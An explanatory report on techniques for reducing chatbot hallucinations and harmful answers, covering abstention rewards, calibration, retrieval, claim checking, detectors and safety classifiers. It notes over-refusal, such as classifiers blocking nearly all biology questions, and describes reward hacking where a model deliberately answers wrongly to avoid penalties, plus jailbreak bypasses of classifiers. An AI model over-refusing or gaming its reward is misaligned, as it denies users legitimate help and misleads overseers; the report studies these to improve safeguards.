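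KARL produced about 8 more right answers than TruthRL in every 100, but also 5 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the harm is less than half the good, rewarding only right answers is better than either method.

Other researchers have adjusted the reward in similar ways. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, lowers the reward for abstaining on questions the model usually gets right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

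### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed penalty trains a model for one level of risk, but the same chatbot may answer questions about both pub quizzes and prescriptions. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. If the target is 90%, at least 90% of the answers the model gives should be right, and it should abstain when it can't be that confident.

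An earlier attempt had failed because the model ignored the target. He and colleagues traced the problem to a common step in reinforcement learning, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Consider a group of two wrong answers and two abstentions:

| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
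|---|---|---|
| Rewards | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −9, −9, 0, 0 |
| After subtracting the average | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −4.5, −4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

The final numbers are identical, so the model can't learn from this group that one penalty is nine times as large as the other. Most groups that affected training contained only two kinds of outcome, like this one.

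He and colleagues left out the division. The penalty for a wrong answer at a target of 99% was then 99 points, so a few such examples could outweigh all the others. They therefore limited training to targets of up to 90% and gradually scaled down the rewards and penalties for high targets. By the end of training, a right answer at a target of 90% scored 0.1 and a wrong one scored −0.9. The ratio is still 1 to 9, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

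A model with 4 billion parameters was tested on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it declined to answer from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. For every 100 questions, it gave roughly 14 fewer right answers and 16 fewer wrong ones. Changing the target had little effect on TruthRL or the earlier method.

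The model still missed the 90% target, and the shortfall was much larger on obscure facts. On a checked version of SimpleQA, the accuracy of a larger model's answers fell an average of 37 percentage points short of the targets tested, about the same as after ordinary training. It answered fewer of these questions, but its answers were hardly more reliable. This may be partly because the training questions covered mathematics and reasoning about documents rather than obscure facts. Anyone using such a target for factual questions should test the model against it on those questions.

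### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

A chatbot can also give its best answer and say how likely that answer is to be right. To train this, a developer needs a reward that is highest when the chatbot states its confidence honestly. The Brier score, long used in weather forecasting, can provide one by penalising each forecast by the square of its error. If the chatbot states a confidence of *c*, its penalty is (1 − *c*)² when the answer is right and *c*² when it is wrong.

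Used alone, this reward lets a model avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with this reward alone in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions they used.

Adding one point for each right answer closes the loophole. If the model has a probability *p* of being right and says so honestly, its expected reward is:

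*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

The reward rises with *p*, so the model gains by being right as often as it can. But if the developer doubles the confidence penalty, the expected reward becomes 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one-half. On hard questions, the model then does better by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

Tan and colleagues found this pattern on questions about documents, some of which had been removed. On the hardest questions, the model was right 21% of the time when they rewarded only right answers and 20% with the balanced reward. With the doubled penalty, it learned to give up selectively and was right only 10% of the time.

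The balanced reward made the model's stated confidence much more accurate but left the numbers of right and wrong answers almost unchanged. Its benefit depends on someone acting on that confidence, for example by hiding every answer below 75%. Using such a cut-off, He and colleagues compared this approach with their own, which trains the model directly to abstain. Stated confidence gave slightly better results in the smaller of their two models, and direct training did better in the larger one.

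Calibration alone is a poor measure of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that a model is perfectly calibrated if it is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence.

### Unlearning invented software packages

For some kinds of falsehood, a developer can train the model to stop producing them instead of teaching it to abstain. Invented software packages are a good candidate, because a program can look up every name in a public register. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, developed a method for Python packages:

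1. They had the model write code for tasks that tended to make it invent packages, then asked it which packages the code needed.
2. They checked every name against a copy of the Python register.
3. They trained the model to make real names more likely and invented names less likely, while keeping the rest of its text close to the original.
4. When a task no longer produced invented names, or after several rounds of training, they had the model reword it and repeated the process.

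For one request about web frameworks, the model had been likely to suggest two packages that didn't exist, "wsgi" and "asgi". After training, it almost always suggested two real ones, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref".

Training that promoted real package names and suppressed invented ones reduced the share of invented names from 21.2% to 2.6% in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. The model's average score on coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0 to 68.6. In a model with 16 billion parameters, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score also fell, from 77.4 to 73.2. In the smaller model, either half of the training alone left about 12% of the names invented.

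The 40 test prompts were all rewordings of the 20 tasks used in training, so the results show that the effect persists when prompts are reworded, but not that it extends to new programming tasks. A package can also exist and still be wrong for the job. Spracklen and colleagues don't claim that the method, which needs to separate false words from the true ones around them, would work for errors spread across a whole clause.

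### Rewards from the model's internal activity

Most of these methods need an answer key, which doesn't exist for a long answer with dozens of claims. A stronger model with web search can check the claims, but doing this for the many thousands of answers needed in training is expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead used probes of the chatbot's internal activity, which can detect signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its answer.

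Prasad and colleagues, at the AI company Goodfire, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check claims written by Gemma-3-12B, then trained probes to reproduce the results. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and that score formed part of the reward. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, to make it harder for Gemma to learn to evade them. The researchers estimate that this method cost about $3,800 for most of the training, compared with $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

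The complete system reduced hallucinated claims by 58%, which breaks down as follows:

- The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place, which accounted for 10 percentage points.
- Retractions and corrections dealt with some of the remaining false claims, which accounted for another 13.
- The other 35 points came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

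Answers contained about 63 claims both before and after training, so the 10% reduction did not come from saying less. Scores on most general tests barely changed, although one fell by 2 points. With the inserted corrections, the average dropped to 59 claims. The probes caught 56% of the false claims, and the model properly corrected or retracted 58% of the ones they caught. Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so any mistakes it makes consistently would not show up in the results.

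Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes whenever the chatbot is in use. Even without this training, Gemma made roughly 30% fewer false claims when the probes flagged its errors and it inserted its own corrections.

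## Giving a chatbot sources and checking its answers

A chatbot trained to say "I don't know" makes fewer errors but leaves some questions unanswered. Developers can often do better by letting it look up the answer. Grounding means basing an answer on documents supplied to the model instead of on what it learned in training. The documents may come from a web search, a company's files or the user.

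### How retrieval works and where it fails

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. If someone in Britain asks how long they have to return a sofa they bought online, the process goes like this:

1. The chatbot decides whether to search. If it does, it turns the question into a query, such as "UK online purchase right to cancel".
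2. A search system looks for matching pages and picks out the most relevant passages. Many systems convert the query and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and choose the passages closest to the query.
3. The software puts those passages into the prompt along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages and cites the pages they came from.

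| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The chatbot doesn't search | It answers from memory and gives a rule that has since changed |
| The search finds the wrong page | The page describes an American shop's 30-day policy |
| The search finds a false page | A seller's website claims that buyers have only 7 days |
| The model misreads the right page | The page allows 14 days to cancel and another 14 to send the sofa back, but the answer allows 14 days for both |
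| The citation doesn't support the answer | The answer is right, but the link leads to a page about goods bought in a shop |

Small failure rates add up. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of getting each of four steps right (searching when it should, finding a good page, reading it correctly and citing it properly), it will get all four right only 81% of the time.

To find out which part is failing, a tester can put the right page into the prompt by hand. If the chatbot then answers correctly, the search was the problem. If it still gets the answer wrong, improving the search won't fix that error.

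Search can also undo some of the data curation. Even if a developer has removed an unreliable website from the training data, the chatbot may still read it while answering a question.

### How much search helps

In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o built to search the web answered 90% of the questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o without search.

SimpleQA suits search unusually well because each question has one short answer that its writers confirmed from web pages. Search should help less when pages disagree or when the answer depends on combining several of them.

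Reading a relevant document is often easy for a chatbot, as it was for most models when Hu and colleagues gave them the scientists' profiles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, saying that retrieval and search tools can largely mitigate errors of knowledge, which leaves errors of reasoning as the harder problem. Tests with longer documents and studies of real products give less reason for confidence.

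### Fidelity to a document

A tester can leave out the search altogether by giving the model a document and asking for a summary. Vectara, a company that sells software for grounded chatbots, runs a well-known leaderboard based on this task:

1. The model receives an article, with instructions to summarise it using only the information it contains, in no more than a fifth of its length. The model may decline if the text is unreadable or insufficient.
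2. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, gives the summary a score from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. Vectara divides the number of failed summaries by the number the model wrote.

Vectara's hallucination rate is quite different from the one on AA-Omniscience. It is a share of summaries, so a summary with one invented detail counts the same as one with ten. A true statement can also count as a hallucination if the article doesn't contain it.

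In late 2025 Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, because the best models had become hard to tell apart. The new articles cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are difficult. One example is a page from a chip manual that explains which pins control how a device starts up.

When the new test launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model and a much more capable one, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These models are now about a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to how today's chatbots would score. Rates were higher for difficult articles and generally rose with length, so a chatbot that does well on news stories may do worse on long contracts or technical manuals.

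Surprisingly, some of the strongest models did worse than a small, cheap one. This may be because the stronger models draw more inferences or add more background knowledge, which the instructions forbid. A correct inference might not bother someone reading a news summary, but it would bother a lawyer who needs to know exactly what a contract says.

With so many articles, the margin of error on 13.6% is less than one percentage point. Mistakes by the detector could affect the results much more than chance. If HHEM wrongly failed 2% of faithful summaries, those mistakes would account for more than half of the best model's 3.3%. Vectara also sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it benefits when customers worry about hallucinations.

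*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Vectara and three universities, examines the detector's weaknesses and proposes another grader, FaithJudge. The researchers also conclude that models given source documents still often contradict them or add unsupported information.

### News answers and medical records

The largest study of chatbots' news answers comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

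The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing as well as inaccurate ones. The journalists found serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading citations, in 31% of answers and major problems with accuracy in 20%. An answer could have both. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The chatbots produced these answers in mid-2025, so newer versions may do better. Broadcasters also have a commercial interest in how chatbots use their work, but the bad citations are still errors.

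News is hard for chatbots partly because the facts change. Summarising a patient's hospital record is easier in one respect, because all the relevant documents are in one place. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of such summaries. In one, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The clinicians classed 44% of those hallucinations as critical. Omissions were more common, at 3.45%.

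At an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, a summary of 50 sentences would have about an even chance of containing at least one hallucination, if the errors were independent. In another study in the review, hospital discharge summaries written by language models contained an average of 2.91 errors, about one more than the 1.82 in those written by doctors.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A grounded answer can also be false even when all its sources are accurate. One such case, which reached court, involved Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In January 2026, a search for the name of a Munich publishing house with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that linked the publisher to fraud. The overview began with "yes", listed the publisher's supposed tricks and advised readers on what to do about them.

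The first source in the overview was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publisher. None of the linked pages connected the two. The overview had apparently combined facts about separate companies, much as a base model might combine two true film records into a false one.

On 28 May 2026 the regional court (LG München I, 2026) prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed claims about the publisher and one of its subsidiaries, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law treats a search engine that lists other people's pages as only indirectly responsible for their contents, so it has to act once someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held Google directly responsible because the overview contained new statements in its own words, including some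 that appeared on none of the linked pages.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that Google could still be liable for a statement that users were able to check. The overview read as a complete answer and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google also pointed to customer reviews that complained about the publisher's subscriptions and service, but those reviews couldn't support linking the publisher to an unrelated company.

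The court thought Google could have caught the error by comparing the overview with the pages it drew on. The publisher had complained on 2 February through a lawyer's letter and then through Google's online form, but a similar overview was still appearing on 10 February.

The ruling is a temporary injunction. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. Google responded that overviews can occasionally misinterpret web content, just as traditional search results can, according to *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026).

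Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view and declined to treat AI search summaries as the search engine's own commercial statements, because users understand that these summarise other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two cases, notes that the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition. The two decisions therefore don't conflict directly, but they rest on different views of what an AI summary is. Vetrugno expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to consider the question in an appeal from a court in Hamm.

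### Comparing several answers by meaning

Developers can also check an answer before the user sees it. One simple method is Kalai and colleagues' two-answer rule, which withholds the answer when two attempts give conflicting answers.

A more precise version asks the question several times, perhaps ten, and measures "semantic entropy". The software groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and calculates how widely the answers are spread:

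semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Here *p*₁ is the share of answers in the first group, *p*₂ the share in the second, and so on. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, about 1.0 if they split into groups of five, three and two, and 2.3 if all ten differ in meaning. The developer chooses a limit and withholds any answer whose entropy is above it.

The method needs no answer key and no access to the model's internal activity, so it works with any chatbot. But generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and another model has to compare their meanings. For long answers, the software has to compare individual claims, because two biographies may agree on a birthplace and disagree on a job. Like the two-answer rule, the method misses errors that the model makes every time.

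### Checking each claim against the sources

When the chatbot has documents to work from, a second program can check its answer against them. This can catch errors that the model repeats every time, if the documents contain the correct information.

Ye and colleagues built a system of this kind for hospital discharge summaries:

1. It turns the patient's record into a graph that links diagnoses, drugs, test results and dates. A plain text search might find a drug's name but miss the fact that a doctor later stopped it.
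2. For each sentence in the summary, it retrieves the relevant part of the graph.
3. A model with 14 billion parameters gives the sentence one of four grades: strongly supported, weakly supported, unsupported or contradicted by the record.
4. It reports the evidence for the grade, so that a doctor can check it.

For example, if a summary gives a patient's aspirin dose as 325 mg but the dose in the record is 81 mg, the system should grade the sentence as contradicted. If the summary mentions an operation that isn't in the record, the system should grade that sentence as unsupported. "The patient has diabetes" might be weakly supported if the record shows long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, but no diagnosis.

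Ye and colleagues tested the system on 1,103 sentences describing 50 patients whose records they hadn't used in training. It caught 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the sentences it flagged as contradictions really were. Its F1 score was 0.83, compared with about 0.64 and 0.63 for two earlier kinds of checker. Instructions tailored to medicine cut the average number of items in each patient's graph from 240 to 58 and raised the F1 score by 43%.

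The system would probably do worse in a hospital. Ye and colleagues tested it on errors planted by another model, such as "no history of diabetes" changed to "history of diabetes", which may be easier to spot than those a chatbot makes by itself. Errors may also be much more common in the test than in practice. If a quarter of the test sentences contained contradictions, the figures above would mean that the system wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. If it performed the same on real summaries where only 1.5% of sentences contradicted the record, only about one flag in eight would be right. A doctor who sees seven false alarms for every real error may soon stop reading the flags.

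If a chatbot answers questions about anything, the checker has to find its own sources, and its search can fail in the same ways as the original one. Checking also takes more computation, since each claim may need its own search.

### Scoring an answer token by token

A detector that needs less computation can score each token as the model writes it. Some detectors read the model's internal activity, as Prasad and colleagues' probes did. The model has already computed this activity to write the answer, so a simple probe adds very little computation. But only someone who runs the model can see its internal activity, so most customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 can't use this method.

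In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false item a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, their probes reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which requires much more computation.

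Min and colleagues instead trained separate small models to detect errors in the finished text, so their method works on answers from any chatbot. They had four larger models mark the errors in answers to mathematics problems, combined the marks, and trained the detectors to reproduce them. The detectors are fast because they score the whole text without writing out an analysis first.

The table gives average results on four sets of mathematics problems. The F1 scores are for answers that contain errors. The last column shows the share of tokens each detector wrongly flagged in entirely correct answers.

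| Detector | F1 score | Correct text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 0.09 | 2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, after training | 0.64 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.48 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 0.66 | 2% |
| QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model | 0.54 | 0.3% |
| o4-mini | 0.71 | 0.1% |

The smallest detector was better at finding errors than QwQ-32B, which has about fifty times as many parameters, but in a correct answer of 1,000 tokens it would wrongly flag about 80, compared with 3 for QwQ-32B. Enlarging the trained detector from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters hardly improved its F1 score but cut false alarms by about 70%, so for users the larger version may be well worth the extra computation.

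GPT-5 and o3 supplied the answer key for this test because careful human marking would have been slow, so the scores measure agreement with those two models. Human raters rated the quality of the mathematics marking 4.63 out of 5, which suggests that the key is good but not perfect.

Detectors can learn clues that work only for the kind of text they were trained on. A detector trained on algebra might learn to look for a dropped minus sign, which won't help it recognise an invented court case. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes only on names and similar details, but the probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics. Min and colleagues report that their detectors, trained only on mathematics, generalise well to other subjects and to answers from other models, though they also looked for ways to improve them on unfamiliar subjects.

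A detector that ranks answers well on a new subject may still need a different cut-off. For example, if the model is less certain about law than about geography, a cut-off chosen on geography questions could flag most of its legal answers, including correct ones. A developer can check this by having people mark a few hundred answers in the new subject, then counting the errors the detector misses and the correct statements it flags.

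## Training against harmful answers and screening conversations

Checking an answer against its sources does little to prevent harm, because a harmful answer can be accurate. Developers therefore train chatbots how to respond to dangerous or delicate requests, and run separate programs that screen conversations for signs of trouble. Both the training and the screening depend on a written policy.

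### Writing the policy

OpenAI's earlier rules on crime were mainly about the request. The model was supposed to refuse if a user seemed to want "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer rules, which are about whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. If someone asks how car thieves work, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods, but no working instructions. If the user says they plan to hurt people, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

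The wording of a policy can greatly affect harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers stopped the model from answering almost any biology question and sent these questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it on new examples. In testing, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, a much vaguer claim than its figure for false alarms. Anthropic chose to keep sending professional questions about virology and toxicology to the weaker model.

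### Writing example answers

Developers next turn the policy into examples. Yuan and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They took a request and added the relevant policy, with an instruction to consult it.
2. They had a reasoning model write out its reasoning and a reply.
3. They had a second model, which also had the policy, judge the reply, and they discarded unsafe ones.
4. They trained the chatbot on the original request, without the policy, followed by the reasoning and the reply.

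The chatbot learns to apply rules that are no longer in the prompt. The examples included full answers to harmless requests, general answers that left out dangerous details, and refusals that gave a reason and suggested an alternative.

Older training focused on when to refuse, which made models too sensitive to the wording of a request. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, then refused a blunter request for the same information. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a study of alternatives to flat refusals, repeats the criticism that such training can be shallow, but relies partly on Yuan and colleagues' paper to support it.

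Yuan and colleagues changed the examples and the later reward together, so their results, given below, don't show how much the examples achieve alone.

### Training on preferences

Examples cover only the replies that someone has written. To go further, developers collect comparisons, in which a person or a model reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. They then train a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. The usual formula connects the scores to the choices:

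probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If two replies have the same score, the formula predicts that judges will split evenly. If reply A scores two points more than reply B, the formula predicts that 88% of judges will choose A. Once the scores fit the comparisons, developers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Researchers at Anthropic used this method in 2022 to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. Later that year they replaced many of the human judgements about harm with those of a model following written principles. OpenAI afterwards tried splitting its policy into separate clauses and rewarding the model for following each one. All of these methods have to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Yuan and colleagues note that too much weight on harmlessness produces over-refusal, while too much on helpfulness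 lets dangerous details through.

Anthropic trains Claude to handle conversations about suicide and self-harm using a mixture of people's preferences and data based on the company's own account of Claude's ideal character. In results Anthropic published in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of messages that showed a clear risk, compared with 97.2% for Opus 4.1, so the share of inappropriate replies halved. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention, while Opus 4.1 refused none.

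These percentages describe the easy cases, where the right response is fairly obvious. The test also included ambiguous cases, such as fiction and indirect expressions of distress, which are harder to grade. The comparison is between two generations of Claude, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

### Giving the safe part of an answer

OpenAI's "safe completions" change what the reward measures. One grader scores a reply's helpfulness, *h*, from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety, *s*, on the same scale. The reward is their product:

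*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply can count as helpful even if it declines the request, as long as it offers useful alternatives. These invented scores for a question about a crime show how the formula works:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
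| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The flat refusal is safe but scores almost nothing, so training pushes the model toward better replies. One weakness, shown in the last row, is that a mildly unsafe reply can score higher than a safe one if it is much more helpful. Whether it does depends on how severely the safety grader penalizes small violations.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other with safe completions, and kept everything else the same. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy then rated the models' replies to 2,000 real requests on crime-related subjects. They rated 87% of the refusal-trained model's replies as safe, compared with 90% of the safe-completion model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and less helpful in 30%,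 and the rest were ties. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe replies.

In a separate comparison graded by a model, safe completions made replies to ambiguous requests safer but did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about crime. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were minor. One would expect minor failures if the reward tolerated small violations.

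Helpfulness rose most for malicious requests, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2. For harmless requests, where over-refusal matters, the gain was small but significant.

Safe completions may also make the remaining failures less serious. On 620 requests related to dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained to give safe completions. The two models differ in many other ways, so this training may not account for the whole difference.

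### Classifiers that watch the conversation

However well a developer trains a chatbot, it will sometimes misjudge a request. Companies therefore run classifiers that read the conversation as it happens and can stop a reply. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built a set to protect Claude against people seeking help with weapons:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of subjects to block and subjects to allow. For chemistry, the first list included acquiring restricted chemicals and the second included explaining high-school chemistry.
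2. They had a model with no training in harmlessness write requests and replies on both lists.
3. They translated and reworded these examples, and added simulated attempts to get around the rules.
4. They fine-tuned one model to check what users send and another to check what the chatbot writes. The second updates its score at every token, so it can cut a reply off partway through.

Sharma and colleagues consider listing the permitted subjects essential because it limits over-refusal. Their first prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by invited testers but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the improved version reduced the success rate of simulated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

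Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system more accurate and reduced the compute it needs. Their classifier reads each reply together with the request, because a reply can look harmless without its context. They also split the work into two stages, so that a classifier that uses less compute screens everything and a better one examines whatever the first flags. In one version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Together they therefore used about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) of the compute needed to run the better classifier on every conversation.

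In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads Claude's internal activity. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and added about 1% to the computation required. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older classifiers. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because if the two systems had been equally strong, and each attempt equally likely to succeed, there would still have been about a one-in-seven chance of finding no more than one vulnerability in the new system.

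Determined users still get past the safeguards of every system that the UK government's AI Security Institute has tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general way around them rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's account of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

A chatbot can also help monitor its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instruct Claude after each reply to state briefly whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it concerns and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little computing because the model has already processed the conversation. With Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority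 ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so a conversation that it and Fable 5 both misjudge doesn't count as a failure.

### One million conversations

False alarms matter more when a classifier blocks replies than when it only counts failures. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

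| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 |

Only about one in six flagged conversations is harmful, so a developer that blocks them all blocks about five harmless conversations for each harmful one. That is worthwhile if a harmful answer does more than five times as much damage as a needless refusal, which is surely the case for help with a weapon but may not be for a rude joke.

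When a problem is rarer, a larger share of flags are wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same classifier were as accurate on single messages, only about one flag in 54 would be correct.

Reducing false alarms makes a classifier's flags much more reliable. If the classifier in the table wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless conversations instead of 0.5%, it would raise about 500 false alarms and two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

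A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations, but catching the last few means flagging many more harmless ones. Suppose that, among 1,000 harmful conversations and about a million harmless ones, it raised the share caught from 95% to 98% and the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 2%. It would stop 30 more harmful conversations and flag about 15,000 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each additional harmful one stopped.

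Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks as a precaution. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than in any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

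How much a false alarm harms a user depends on how the flagged request is handled. Anthropic reported that at launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, so many affected users would have received a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. This makes a wide safety margin easier to justify for a student with a biology question, but not for a researcher who is paying for the stronger model.

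### Responding to a user in crisis

Blocking the conversation is usually the wrong response when a user is in danger, because someone who writes that they can't go on may feel worse if the chatbot refuses to talk. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to respond with sympathy and direct the user to a helpline, a professional or someone they trust.

On claude.ai, a classifier also checks for signs of suicidal thoughts. When it detects them, the site displays a banner with ways to reach a trained person through a helpline network covering more than 170 countries. The classifier is meant to flag fictional stories about suicide as well as personal statements. This is reasonable because a novelist can ignore an unnecessary banner and keep working, which a refusal would prevent.

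According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models in September 2025. The company says these models apply safety rules more consistently. It also planned to let people add trusted contacts.

For the October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, clinicians helped OpenAI define good and bad replies and wrote ideal ones. Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones. Compared with GPT-4o, the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies in difficult conversations about psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's automated tests found larger improvements, but they compared the update with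 the previous version of GPT-5 rather than with GPT-4o, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The clinicians' results are still a reason to be cautious about the automated scores.

A user may also reveal a danger gradually or across separate conversations. They might describe a grievance against a colleague on Monday, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask about the colleague's routine. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious risk. A specially trained model writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

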